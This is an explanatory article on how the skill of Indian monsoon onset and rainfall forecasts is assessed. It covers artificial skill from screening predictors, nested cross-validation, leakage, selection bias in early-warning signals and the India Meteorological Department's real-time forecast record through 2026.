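In the original paper, Stolbova and colleagues designed and tested the method on the same years. After Bürger objected, they published a correction on 14 June 2017. In it, they acknowledged errors in their test of the method's settings, added an analysis meant to exclude the bias, and thanked Bürger and two reviewers for raising the problem. They also added a section on the method's limitations to the supplement. In 2019, Bürger argued that the correction did not fix the main problems.

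His simplest objection uses a number from the supplement. Forecasting the average date every year would have been within 7 days of the actual date in 75% of years, compared with 73% for the tipping-element method. The difference is one year out of 51. The skill score is (73 − 75)/(100 − 75), or −0.08, so the method did no better than climatology by its own measure of success.

Bürger also objects to justifying the 7-day tolerance on the grounds that the reanalysis does not fix the onset date precisely. By that logic, a researcher with worse data could allow a wider window and report more successes. The objection is sound, but a wide window does little harm if the baseline gets the same one. Here the baseline got the same window and did slightly better than the forecasts.

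The correlations depend heavily on the years included. The corrected paper uses 1965–2004 to set up the method and 2005–2015 to test it, and reports a correlation of 0.62 for the test years. Bürger found 0.28 over the full 1965–2015 period, and 0.24 when he compared the forecasts with the Department's dates for 1965–2007. He sees no reason to prefer the test years. If the relation between precursor and onset was stable, all the years should count, and if it was not, the earlier years were a poor basis for the method. The test period is also less independent than it looks, because the map of growing fluctuations that identifies the two regions covers 1958–2001, which includes 37 of the 51 forecast years.

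The critique has weak points too. Bürger did not receive the data despite several requests, so he read the forecasts off a published graph, and his correlations are therefore approximate. His statement that the method has no significant skill is based on the correlation of 0.24. For the correlation of 0.28, which uses the onset dates that the method was designed for, his table gives a 2.5% probability of getting such a result without skill. That is significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the 1% level he uses in the table. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a correlation of 0.28 can reduce the error by only about 4%.

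### Hindcasts from a climate model

A forecaster can also simulate the coming weeks instead of using indices. In *Prediction of Indian summer monsoon onset using dynamical subseasonal forecasts*, Alessandri, Borrelli and colleagues (2015) ran a model of the atmosphere and ocean for two months from around 1 May of each year from 1989 to 2005. Their poster on this forecasting system describes nine runs a year, each starting from atmospheric conditions on a different day, from four days before the start date to four days after it. A real-time forecaster would not have had the last of these until 5 May, so the lead time is slightly shorter than the nominal start date suggests.

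The wind rule of Wang and colleagues gave onset dates for each run that have a correlation of 0.65 with onsets in the reanalysis and 0.70 with the Department's official dates. A second rule, based on the movement of moisture, gave a lower correlation of 0.52 with the reanalysis. The 0.70 that Bürger quotes is therefore the best result among the combinations tried. Under both rules the simulated monsoon came about four days too early on average, which a forecaster can correct by adding four days.

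Bürger considers these the best verified onset forecasts of those he compares. He argues that a physical model has relatively few constants, which modellers normally set without using the onset dates, whereas a regression model has to learn everything from those dates. The argument is good, but the choice of detection rule and wind threshold could still introduce a little artificial skill.

The table below adds approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the number of test years using the usual formula for a correlation. They do not account for artificial skill.

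| Method | Target | Test years | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component regression | Kerala | 1997–2007 (11) | 0.78 | 0.34 to 0.94 |
| Climate model | Kerala | 1989–2005 (17) | 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Tipping elements, late years only | Eastern Ghats | 2005–2015 (11) | 0.62 | 0.03 to 0.89 |
| Tipping elements, all years | Eastern Ghats | 1965–2015 (51) | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.52 |
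| Tipping elements, Department's dates | Eastern Ghats | 1965–2007 (43) | 0.24 | −0.07 to 0.50 |

The regression and the climate model look better than the tipping-element method, but the ranges are so wide that their lead is less certain than it appears from the correlations. The comparison also mixes two targets and several periods. Bürger calls for a trial in which every method forecasts the same onsets under one strict protocol, with test data not used to build any method.

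Alessandri and colleagues also used the climate model for an experiment that a regression on past dates does not allow. They repeated the hindcasts with a less realistic starting atmosphere, taken from a simulation given only observed sea temperatures. This made forecasts of early onsets significantly worse, but not forecasts of late onsets. Some of the useful information about early onsets is therefore in the state of the atmosphere around 1 May. From that state, the model can simulate the slow waves of wind and rain that move north over the Indian Ocean and trigger the monsoon in some early years. The starting conditions no longer have a noticeable effect by the end of May, which Alessandri and colleagues suggest is why late onsets are hard to predict. The hindcasts cover 17 years, so each group contains only about six onsets.

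### Forecasting the season's rainfall

Farmers and water managers also need to know how much rain the season will bring. The usual predictand is the average rainfall over India from June to September. Forecasters have long related it to conditions in the preceding winter and spring through an equation of the form

rainfall = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a precursor and the coefficients come from past years.

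El Niño is the best known of these precursors. It moves the main area of rising air over the tropical Pacific eastwards, which weakens the monsoon. *On the El Niño-Indian monsoon predictive relationships* (Rajeevan and Pai, 2007) reports that most severe droughts in India have come with an El Niño, but fewer than half of El Niños have brought deficient rainfall. Forecasting a deficit in every El Niño year would therefore predict most of the severe droughts, but more than half of the forecasts would be wrong.

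The Department has therefore combined El Niño with other precursors. Di Capua, Kretschmer and colleagues review several of them in *Long-Lead Statistical Forecasts of the Indian Summer Monsoon Rainfall* (2019). Warm water in the south-eastern Indian Ocean in February and March may add moisture through evaporation. A large pressure difference between northern and southern Europe in January precedes stronger monsoons, perhaps because it changes the winds that affect snow cover in Asia.

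These relations are nonstationary (they change over time). For example, the correlation between El Niño and Indian rainfall has weakened in recent decades, and the Department made major changes to its rainfall model in 2003, 2007 and 2012. A longer record provides more years for fitting a regression, but the relation in some of those years may no longer hold.

### Filtering precursors by partial correlation

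Di Capua and colleagues tried to automate the choice of precursors. They correlated summer rainfall from 1979 to 2016 with air temperature and sea-level pressure around the world in the preceding January and February. They then averaged neighbouring points into one region wherever the correlations were significant and had the same sign. This gave 140 candidate precursors (112 temperature regions and 28 pressure regions) for 38 summers of rainfall.

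They then used a causal discovery algorithm to remove candidates whose correlation with rainfall other candidates could explain. It relies on partial correlation. To test precursor x with z held constant, one regresses both x and rainfall on z and correlates what is left over. Suppose that x has a correlation of 0.48 with rainfall and 0.7 with z, and that z has a correlation of 0.6 with rainfall. The partial correlation is

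(0.48 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.11

Almost all of the apparent link between x and rainfall was due to z, so the algorithm would drop x. It repeats the test, controlling for two or more other candidates at a time, and keeps only the precursors whose partial correlation stays significant in every test.

One of the actual cases was much closer. January temperature over Central Asia had a correlation of −0.48 with summer rainfall. The correlation strengthened to −0.61 with one other region held constant, but weakened to −0.30 with two held constant. The p-value was then 0.05, at the threshold for removal. The algorithm dropped the region, but slightly different data from one summer could have changed the result.

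The selection kept five of the 140 candidates: Arctic temperature in January and in February, air pressure over the central Pacific in January, and February temperatures north of Indonesia and over the South Atlantic. Di Capua and colleagues call them causal precursors, but caution that this means causal relative to the variables they examined. The algorithm cannot detect a variable outside that set that drives both a precursor and the rainfall. They suggest that Arctic warmth might strengthen the monsoon by reducing snow cover, but also that the Arctic might only be responding to the tropics. Earlier research had found that the monsoon influences the South Atlantic, and they propose that the South Atlantic also influences the monsoon. These explanations came after the selection, so they add less support than a mechanism proposed beforehand would.

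### Choosing precursors with and without the test years

For the first test, Di Capua and colleagues fitted a regression on the five precursors to data from 1979–2003 and used it to hindcast 2004–2016. At a lead time of four months, the correlation between hindcasts and observations was 0.85. Over the whole 1979–2016 period, the area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for the driest 30% of summers and 0.96 for the wettest 30%.

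The coefficients came only from the earlier years, but the algorithm chose the five precursor regions using all 38 years, including the test years. Di Capua and colleagues acknowledge this and reserve the word "forecast" for a stricter test.

They offer the Akaike information criterion as evidence against overfitting. This score falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra coefficient, so lower is better. All five precursors score 32.5 and the best set of four scores 32.7, a negligible difference. The comparison also starts from the five precursors already selected from 140 candidates, so it does not correct for that selection.

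Di Capua and colleagues also ran a stricter test that imitates real forecasting. They switched to a rainfall record that begins in 1901, chose the precursors and fitted the equation on 30 years of data, and forecast the 31st year. Then they moved the window forward one year and repeated the process. At four months' lead, the correlation between forecast and observed rainfall was 0.37 for 1981–2004 and 0.15 for the whole period from 1931 to 2004. At two months' lead, it was 0.41 and 0.20. The method failed entirely between 1957 and 1980, which they link to a slow cycle in Pacific temperatures.

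They attribute the drop from 0.85 mainly to nonstationary precursors. That probably explains part of it, since the regions the algorithm selected changed from one period to another. The two rainfall records also differ, with a correlation of only 0.58 in the years they share, although both are meant to measure the same thing. But the stricter test also excluded the test years from the selection of precursors, and with so many candidates and so few summers, that alone could account for much of the drop. The 0.37 is the better guide to what a user could have expected. A correlation of 0.37 would reduce the root mean square error by about 7%, compared with 47% for 0.85.

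Di Capua and colleagues also compare these results with the Department's rainfall forecasts for 1988–2004, which had a correlation of 0.22 with actual rainfall. Their method reached about 0.35 in the same years. With 17 summers, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The Department also issued its forecasts before the outcome was known, while Di Capua and colleagues designed their method afterwards. For wet summers in those years, their method's area under the ROC curve was 0.85 at four months' lead but 0.54 at two months. Forecasts normally improve as the season gets closer, so at least one of the two figures is probably due in large part to chance.

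Because different regions seemed to matter in different phases of the Pacific, they also built separate forecasts for warm and cool years. At two months' lead, this improved the detection of dry summers in 1981–2004 but slightly lowered the overall correlation. At four months' lead, the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Even if the monsoon responds to different precursors in each phase, splitting the record leaves only about half as many years for identifying them.

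## Statistical tests: how few cases produce false skill

The correlation in Di Capua and colleagues' rainfall hindcasts fell by more than half when the precursors were chosen without using the test years. Choosing the best of many candidates can produce false skill even if every candidate is useless.

### The best of many useless candidates

Take a record of 26 years, such as the 1975–2000 period in which Pai and Nair screened predictors of the Kerala onset. A useless candidate will still have some correlation r with the 26 onset dates by chance. The standard test converts r into

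t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of years. For 26 years, chance alone takes t beyond ±2.06 in 5% of cases, which corresponds to a correlation beyond ±0.39.

A researcher who tests 100 useless candidates at the 5% significance level should expect about five to pass. The probability that none passes is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. DelSole (2010), in *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction*, quotes this reasoning from a 1914 paper by Gilbert Walker, who ran the India Meteorological Department and pioneered the use of correlations to forecast the monsoon.

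| Useless candidates | Expected number beyond ±0.39 | Chance that at least one passes | Typical best correlation (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 0.52 |
| 500 | 25 | almost 100% | 0.59 |

The table assumes that the candidates are independent. Values at neighbouring points on a weather map tend to rise and fall together, so a map with thousands of points contains far fewer independent candidates. DelSole estimated the number from how quickly correlations fade with distance, and got about 505 for April averages of seven variables, including pressure, temperature and winds at several heights. Researchers often screen several months and add sea temperature, snow or soil moisture, so a pool of several hundred is realistic.

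The six predictors in the Department's onset model had absolute correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 with the onset dates in those 26 years. Four of the six reach 0.52, the typical best of 100 useless candidates. Nobody outside the project can say how surprising this is because, as Bürger points out, the number of candidates is unknown. With 100 independent, useless candidates, the best would reach 0.65 about 3% of the time. With 500, it would do so about 15% of the time, and on average about three candidates would reach 0.52.

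The predictors may still be real, since a real predictor would pass the same screening. Other researchers, for example, also linked the date of the pre-monsoon rainfall peak to the onset. But the correlations alone are not enough to distinguish real predictors from those that passed by chance.

Some researchers do publish the size of the pool. Parthasarathy, Diaz and Eischeid (1988), in *Prediction of all-India summer monsoon rainfall with regional and large-scale parameters*, kept 11 of 31 candidates. They required each one to correlate strongly with rainfall and to have significantly different averages in wet and dry years. If all 31 had been useless and independent, one or two would have passed at the 5% level, so luck in this screening is unlikely to explain why 11 did. But some of the 31 may have been on the list because earlier researchers had noticed their correlation with the same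 rainfall record, in which case the real pool was larger.

Fitting several predictors at once adds more false skill, even without screening, because each extra coefficient lets the equation fit some of the random variation in the data. On average, k useless predictors account for a share k/(n − 1) of the variance, so with 26 years of data, five of them account for 20%, a correlation of about 0.45. In *Artificial Skill and Overfitting*, DelSole (2010) fits a small set of points with a straight line, which has a standard error of 3.76, and with a fifth-degree polynomial, which has a standard error of 3.01. The smaller error is no reason to prefer the polynomial for forecasting, because its extra terms will nearly always bring it closer to the points, whatever the true relation is.

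### Random numbers that pass cross-validation

The usual safeguard is cross-validation. In its simplest form, called leave-one-out, the researcher removes one year, fits the equation to the others, forecasts the removed year, and repeats this for every year. This imitates real forecasting only if the removed year had no influence on the equation.

DelSole and Shukla showed in 2009 how badly this can fail. In the version DelSole presents, he generated 200 series of random numbers, one for each year, and correlated each series with India's June to September rainfall. The best had a correlation of 0.38 over 57 years, about as expected from the arithmetic above. When he then ran leave-one-out cross-validation on that series alone, it still appeared to predict rainfall, even though its numbers were random.

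Cross-validation fails here because removing one year out of 57 barely changes the fitted line. Tippett (2010), in *Pitfalls of cross validation*, gives a formula for the size of the change. If a year's error is e when the researcher fits the line to all years, its error in leave-one-out is

e / (1 − v)

where v measures how much that year influences the line. For a straight line, v averages 2/n.

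Suppose the best useless candidate in 26 years has a correlation of 0.5. The error of the fitted line is √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87 standard deviations. The average v is 0.077, so cross-validation raises the error to about 0.94. Climatology, which forecasts the average of the other 25 years, has an error of 1.04 by the same formula. The useless candidate's error still appears about 10% lower than climatology's, compared with 13% lower before cross-validation. Cross-validation corrects for fitting the line, but not for picking the candidate that happened to match all 26 years.

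The problem also affects real predictors. DelSole found the pattern of January–March ocean temperatures that correlated with monsoon rainfall, and another for April–June, and used the strength of each pattern as a predictor. In 1950–1989, the two together accounted for 74% of the variance in rainfall, a correlation of 0.86. The standard test put the probability of such a close fit arising by chance at less than one in ten billion, and the result survived cross-validation. In 1990–2006, which he had kept out of the whole procedure, the correlation between forecast and observed rainfall was −0.12. Seventeen years is a small sample, but the 95% range around −0.12 reaches only about 0.4, well below 0.86. Screening the ocean data for patterns that correlated with rainfall is enough to explain the collapse, though a change in the climate might explain part of it.

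Tippett describes a more elaborate procedure used in practice. The researcher takes 40 climate model runs, keeps those that correlate well with observations, reduces them to principal components, keeps the components that predict well, and cross-validates the result. The cross-validated correlation was 0.84. Tippett then applied the same steps 1,000 times to random numbers and got an average correlation of 0.8. The 0.84 is therefore almost no evidence of skill, though the original forecast may have had some.

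Criteria that penalise complexity do not solve the problem either. Tippett (2010), in *Predictor selection*, compared several of them on real and random predictors of winter temperature and concluded that "all can be fooled given enough chances". These included the Akaike information criterion, which Di Capua and colleagues cite.

DelSole also compared the six predictors behind the Department's May 2006 rainfall forecast with the six of 200 random series that correlated best with rainfall. After allowing for the screening of predictors, he concluded that the skill of some operational forecasts was consistent with no skill. This does not show that they had none, because a short record can also hide modest skill.

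### Screening inside each fold

The remedy is to repeat the screening every time data are left out. Researchers call each left-out block of years a fold, and the full procedure nested cross-validation:

1. Set aside one fold, for example seven years out of 34.
2. Using only the other years, compute averages and trends, draw the correlation maps and choose the predictors.
3. Split those other years again to choose any remaining settings, such as the number of predictors.
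4. Fit the equation to all the years outside the fold and forecast the years inside it.
5. Repeat for each fold, and score only the forecasts from step 4.

Step 3 needs the inner split because picking the best setting is also a form of screening. If ten versions of a method are equally good, one will look best by chance, and the years used to choose it can't give a fair estimate of its skill.

With useless candidates, the false skill now disappears. The predictor chosen in step 2 may have a correlation of 0.5 in the other years, but it has no relation to the years in the fold, so it moves the forecast up or down at random, typically by half a standard deviation. The error becomes about √(1 + 0.5²), or 1.12 standard deviations, which is worse than climatology.

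Deman, Koppa and colleagues (2022), in *Seasonal prediction of Horn of Africa long rains using machine learning*, measured the difference on real data. They hindcast March–May rainfall in the Horn of Africa's drylands for 1981–2014 with four methods: two kinds of regression that shrink their coefficients, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and a small neural network. Many of their predictors were ocean or wind conditions in regions where past values correlated with the rainfall.

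When these regions were screened on all 34 years, the correlation between hindcast and observed rainfall was often above 0.4 for the best method. The hindcasts often beat those of SEAS5, the seasonal model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Moving the screening inside five cross-validation folds, with nothing else changed, produced correlations that rarely exceeded 0.2 and were sometimes negative, and all four methods did worse than SEAS5. The corrected hindcasts stayed close to the average, so they missed almost every extreme year.

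Deman and colleagues also redrew the correlation maps for slightly different periods, and the promising regions changed. Any forecaster with a correlation map can easily do the same check. If dropping a few years makes a region disappear, its correlation was probably a coincidence.

When cases are few, nested cross-validation can miss predictors that screening the full record would find, because each fold leaves only about 27 of the 34 years for screening and fitting. The selected predictors may also differ between folds, so the score measures how well the selection method works, and only indirectly how well the final list that a forecaster would use next year works.

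The years left out in each fold must also be independent of the training years. Tippett forecast monthly ocean temperatures six months ahead, using data from 1982–2009. When he left out one month at a time, cross-validation selected an equation with 66 components and gave an average correlation of 0.64. When he left out a whole year at a time, it selected six components and the correlation fell to 0.42. Ocean temperature changes slowly, so a single missing month could largely be inferred from the months on either side. *Taking the Garbage Out of Data-Driven Prediction Across Climate Timescales* (Furtado, Molina and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving out continuous blocks, with a gap between them and the training years.

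In very short records, even how the years are divided for cross-validation can determine the result. DelSole and Banerjee (2017), in *Statistical Seasonal Prediction Based on Regularized Regression*, related summer temperature around Texas to Pacific Ocean temperature using 33 years of observations. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave skill scores of 0.9 or more, but ten-fold cross-validation gave no significant skill for any version of the method. They could not find a clear reason for the difference and warned against estimating such regression equations from so few years.

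Leave-one-out cross-validation can also understate skill. Leaving out a wet year makes the average of the remaining years slightly drier, and vice versa. A climatology forecast computed this way therefore has a correlation of exactly −1 with the outcome, even though its errors are only slightly larger than normal. A negative cross-validated correlation may mean only that the method has no skill, so it is not a reason to reverse the forecast.

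### Predictors measured after the event

Cross-validation can't detect that a predictor's value would have been unknown when the forecast was made. In DelSole and Shukla's 2002 study of equations for forecasting monsoon rainfall, the most useful predictor appeared to be the average winter temperature of northern Europe. They later discovered that they had matched each monsoon with the winter that followed it.

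A correction published in 2006 used European temperature from the winter before the monsoon, along with an updated rainfall record, and the temperature was no longer an important predictor. Temperature in the winter after the monsoon may have correlated with rainfall because the monsoon, or something that also drove it, affected European weather months later, or the correlation may have been a coincidence. In either case, forecasters could not have used it in May, because that winter had not happened yet.

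Researchers call this kind of error leakage, meaning that information about the outcome gets into the inputs. Testing on left-out years doesn't reveal it when every year has the same fault. The only protection is to check when a forecaster could first have had each input.

Leakage can also occur less obviously, during preprocessing. Furtado and colleagues removed the warming trend from a temperature series, training on 1940–2010 and testing on 2011–2024. When they estimated the trend from the whole period instead of the training years, the detrended temperatures for the test years were much lower. The input for 2011 also depended partly on temperatures up to 2024. They therefore advise splitting the data before any processing, and computing averages, trends and scales from the training years only.

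### What eleven years can show

Suppose that a forecaster has avoided all these errors. A score from a few years is still imprecise. For a correlation, the usual 95% interval comes from a transformation that makes the random error nearly the same size whatever the true correlation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For Pai and Nair's hindcasts, r is 0.78 and n is 11. This gives z = 1.05 with a standard error of 0.35, so the interval for z is 1.05 ± 1.96 × 0.35, or about 0.35 to 1.74. Converting both ends back to correlations gives 0.34 to 0.94, the range in the earlier table. The forecasts would cut the root mean square error by 6% compared with climatology at the lower end and by 66% at the upper end. With the same correlation over 50 years, the interval for r would be 0.64 to 0.87.

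The calculation assumes that the years are independent. If conditions carry over from one year to the next, the record contains less information than the same number of independent years would, and Furtado and colleagues advise estimating the effective sample size first. A common approximation multiplies n by (1 − ab)/(1 + ab), where a and b are the year-to-year autocorrelations of forecast and outcome. If both were 0.5, eleven years would count as about seven, and the lower end of the interval would fall almost to zero. The interval also does not account for screening.

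A simpler way to compare two forecasts is to count the years in which each was closer to the outcome. DelSole and Tippett (2016) recommend this sign test partly because it does not require the errors to follow a bell curve. A method no better than climatology should win about half the years. In 11 years, it would win at least eight about 11% of the time by chance and at least nine about 3% of the time, so a method needs nine wins to pass at the 5% level. The test doesn't account for the size of the errors, so a method can win nine years narrowly, lose two badly and still pass.

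### Records chosen because they ended in a shift

Researchers who study early-warning signals have fewer candidates to screen, but they often choose cases by the outcome. They take a lake or an ancient climate known to have shifted, look at the years before the shift, and find rising variance or autocorrelation. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this with a mistake in a California criminal trial.

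In *People v. Collins*, a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. A man who matched it was convicted, but the California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. The probability that an innocent person matches is different from the probability that a person who matches is innocent, since several innocent people may match in a large population.

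For warning signals, the corresponding mistake is to confuse how often a shift follows the signal with how often the signal precedes a shift. Suppose that 90% of systems about to shift show rising autocorrelation, 30% of stable systems also show it by chance, and 5% of all systems shift within the period of interest. Out of 1,000 systems, 45 show the signal and shift, while 285 show it and remain stable, so a system with the signal has only about a 14% chance of shifting. The eight ancient climate shifts mentioned earlier can help estimate the 90% figure but not the 30% figure, which requires data from systems that remained stable.

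Boettiger and Hastings also show that choosing records by their outcome can create the signal. They simulated a population that recovers from moderate losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. Birth and death rates followed fixed rules, so the population was never approaching a bifurcation, and any collapse was due to chance. Of the 1,000 populations they simulated, 266 collapsed.

They measured variance and autocorrelation in a moving window over the stretch just before each of those 266 collapses. They scored the trend with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of points in a series. It is 1 if the later value is always higher and −1 if it is always lower. Many of the collapsed populations had much stronger upward trends than populations simulated under the same rules but not selected for collapse. A second model, with two nonzero stable states, gave a similar result.

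A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a quick run of losses. During the run, each value is close to the one before it and far from the long-term average. This raises autocorrelation and variance in the last windows before the crossing, even though the population's tendency to recover has not weakened.

Boettiger and Hastings do not count these signals as successes, even though every one of those populations collapsed. They argue that when a forecaster would have issued the warning, the population was still being pulled back strongly and would probably have recovered. Their argument is convincing, though a population in the middle of such a run is in more danger than usual. Other populations make similar runs and turn back, and a study of collapsed populations leaves them out.

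Cutting off the record earlier does not reliably solve the problem. The researcher would need to know where the stable state lies, and that state moves as a system approaches a real bifurcation. An earlier cut would also discard some of the genuine signal.

Boettiger and Hastings had more success with a stricter test. They fitted a model of a system approaching a saddle-node, with one parameter for the speed of approach. The estimate of that parameter did not differ from zero in any of the 266 collapsed populations, so this test raised no false alarms. They caution that it may not be immune to the same bias. The comparison also doesn't measure how many real approaches the test would miss. They think it is safest to run an experiment with replicates and keep all the outcomes, including the systems that never shift.

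### What helps, and what it costs

A permutation test can account for screening. The researcher shuffles the onset dates among the years, which destroys any real relation, then repeats the entire procedure, including the screening, and records the score. After 1,000 shuffles, the share that score at least as well as the real data estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as good. DelSole made a similar comparison on a small scale for ocean temperature and monsoon rainfall. The real pattern accounted for 39% of the variance in rainfall, while three patterns from randomly chosen temperature fields accounted for 28%, 31% and 32%. Most of the real pattern's apparent strength would therefore have appeared without any real relation.

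The test requires a record of every candidate, including those rejected after a quick look at a map. Shuffling is also valid only if the years are interchangeable, and they are not if both series have a trend. Shuffling blocks of years preserves short-term persistence, but a short record has few blocks to shuffle.

Tippett warns in *Pitfalls of statistical forecasting* that correcting for every candidate tested also makes real predictors harder to detect. With 100 candidates and 26 years, dividing the 5% significance threshold by 100 raises the required correlation from 0.39 to about 0.63. A predictor whose true correlation is 0.5 would reach that level only about one time in six. Testing fewer candidates is the most effective way to avoid this loss.

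Shrinkage keeps all the candidates but pulls their coefficients towards zero. Ridge regression, for example, minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients

so a larger λ brings the forecast closer to the long-term average. Lasso regression penalises the absolute values instead, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Ridge suits a case where many predictors each matter a little, and lasso one where only a few matter. With few years, the data can rarely show which applies. The researcher must also choose λ without using the test years. Shrinkage does not undo earlier screening: in the study by Deman and colleagues, ridge and lasso had some of the highest false skill when the screening used all years.

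Physical knowledge can shorten the list of candidate predictors before anyone checks correlations. Deman and colleagues chose some of their predictors by tracing where the moisture in the region's rain had evaporated and using land and ocean conditions in those places. They could choose these predictors outside the cross-validation folds because the choice did not depend on how much rain fell in each year. However, an incomplete physical theory may exclude the best predictor. DelSole suggests limiting the number of predictors in advance to about a tenth of the number of independent cases, which means two or three for 26 years.

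A climate model can also supply the cases that the record lacks. DelSole and Banerjee fitted their Texas equations to a large collection of model runs instead of the 33 observed summers. Some of these equations predicted the observed temperatures with significant skill, even though no observations were used to fit them. This works only if the model reproduces the real link between ocean and land. In their main test, the equations used ocean temperatures from the same summer. A forecaster in spring would have to predict those first, and the climate models did that poorly.

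Pooling similar cases, such as onsets in several districts, increases the sample but assumes that the precursor works the same way in each. Pooling adds less information if the cases share the same weather. For estimating the average outcome, ten districts whose outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent districts.

Forecasts registered in advance protect against screening and leakage if the forecaster fixes the method and publishes every forecast, including the failures, but collecting enough of them can take many years. Fan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the tipping-element method had successfully predicted monsoon onset over the Eastern Ghats since 2016, again counting a forecast as successful if it fell within seven days of the onset. Always forecasting the average date (climatology) succeeds in about 75% of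 years, so it would have about a 32% chance of succeeding four years in a row. If the method's true success rate were 85%, it would take about 100 years of forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the method beats climatology on this measure. A score based on the size of each miss uses more of the information and could show a difference in fewer years.

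## Forecasts issued in advance: monsoon and recession records

The India Meteorological Department (IMD) has issued a real-time forecast of the monsoon's onset over Kerala every year since 2005. In mid-May it publishes a predicted date with a stated error of four days either way, and it counts the forecast as correct if onset falls within that window.

The Department counts every forecast from 2005 to 2025 as correct except the one for 2015, according to Financial Express' *Monsoon onset seen after June 3, delay due to weak wind conditions* (2026). In 2026 the Department forecast onset on 26 May, but the monsoon arrived on 4 June, which brings the record to 20 correct forecasts in 22 years.

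A fixed forecast of 1 June would have been within four days of the onset in about half of the years from 1948 to 2003. At that rate, the chance of at least 20 hits in 22 years would be about 1 in 9,000. But onsets have recently been closer to 1 June, falling within four days of it in 8 of the 12 years from 2015 to 2026. At this higher rate, the chance is still about 1%, so the count is good evidence that the forecasts have some skill.

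### How much better than 1 June?

The table compares the size of each forecast error since 2015 with the error from always forecasting 1 June. The first five rows come from an official press release that Ten News (2020) reproduced.

| Year | Forecast | Onset | Department's miss (days) | Miss of 1 June (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30 May | 5 June | 6 | 4 |
| 2016 | 7 June | 8 June | 1 | 7 |
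| 2017 | 30 May | 30 May | 0 | 2 |
| 2018 | 29 May | 29 May | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 6 June | 8 June | 2 | 7 |
| 2020 | 5 June | 1 June | 4 | 0 |
| 2021 | 31 May | 3 June | 3 | 2 |
| 2022 | 27 May | 29 May | 2 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 June | 8 June | 4 | 7 |
| 2024 | 31 May | 30 May | 1 | 2 |
| 2025 | 27 May | 24 May | 3 | 8 |
| 2026 | 26 May | 4 June | 9 | 3 |

Over all twelve years, the Department missed by 2.9 days on average and 1 June by 4.0, a skill of 0.27. Other choices of years give very different results:

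| Period | Department's average miss (days) | Average miss of 1 June (days) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| 2015–2025 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.42 |
| 2020–2025 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| 2020–2026 | 3.7 | 3.6 | −0.04 |

From 2020 to 2025 the forecasts did modestly better than climatology, but including 2026 makes them slightly worse. The choice of starting year matters too, and the forecasts look best from 2015 to 2025. The twelve-year figure is the fairest of these because it uses the most years, but it is still imprecise. In eight of the twelve years the Department's forecast was closer to the onset date than 1 June was, and a method with no skill would do at least that well about 19% of the time.

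The share of hits also depends on the width of the window. The Department's forecasts for 2020 and 2023 were off by exactly four days. With a four-day window, the Department has ten hits in the twelve years, and a fixed forecast of 1 June has eight. With a three-day window, the Department has eight and the fixed forecast has seven. But the Department announced its window in advance, so it could not widen it after seeing the onset dates.

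Bürger suspected that the correlation of 0.78 that Pai and Nair reported for their hindcasts was inflated. The published real-time forecasts have a correlation of 0.81 from 2015 to 2025, and 0.67 with 2026 included. The 95% range around 0.67 is 0.16 to 0.90, so a sizeable drop from the hindcasts is possible, but the forecasts show no sign of the collapse that DelSole found with ocean temperatures. Any artificial skill in the hindcasts was probably small.

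The India Meteorological Department both forecasts the monsoon's onset and declares it, so it might favour a declaration near its own forecast date. Heavy rain in parts of Kerala in late May 2026 gave it an opportunity to do this, but officials said that the rain was not the monsoon, according to ABP Live's *Southwest Monsoon Delay Explained*. The Department waited until the winds and rain met its criteria, even though this resulted in its largest forecast error in the table.

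### A model that changes

The Department's press releases for 2020, 2021 and 2022 list the same six predictors (IMD, *Forecast of the Onset Date of Southwest Monsoon*, 2021 and 2022). Four of these predictors roughly match the operational list given earlier.

The other two predictors differ. The earlier list has sea surface temperature in the south-eastern Indian Ocean, while the press releases have wind high in the atmosphere over the eastern equatorial Indian Ocean. One of the predictors based on outgoing longwave radiation covers Indochina in the earlier list and the South China Sea in the press releases. All three press releases describe the model in the same words, as an indigenously developed statistical model with an error of four days, and none mentions a change.

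The 22-year record therefore comes from a series of related models. It is useful evidence for deciding whether to trust the Department's next forecast, because it reflects how well the Department builds and revises its equations, but it is weaker evidence about any one set of predictors. In the three years for which press releases confirm the newer list of predictors, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.0 days, compared with 1.7 days for forecasting 1 June every year. Three years are far too few to conclude that the change made the forecasts worse.

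Forecasters have good reason to revise a model, since relations between precursors and onset may change with the climate. But each revised model has to be tested from the start, so a forecaster who replaces predictors every ten years will never have more than ten real-time forecasts from the same equation.

### The 2026 miss

The 2026 monsoon seemed early at first. It reached the Andaman Sea, far to the east of Kerala, on 16 May, about six days ahead of schedule. This was weak evidence about when it would reach Kerala, because the Department had stated in earlier press releases that past data show no association between the two arrival dates.

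The monsoon then stalled. The Department revised its window for Kerala to 28 May to 3 June, according to Vikaspedia's *South west monsoon updates*, but the onset missed that window too, coming one day late. On 2 June the Department forecast an onset around 4 June, as Mint's *Southwest monsoon delayed, likely to set in over Kerala around June 4* (2026) reported. This forecast was correct but had a lead time of only two days. Conditional climatology gave a nearly as accurate date earlier. In past years with no onset by the end of 31 May, the median onset date was 5 June.

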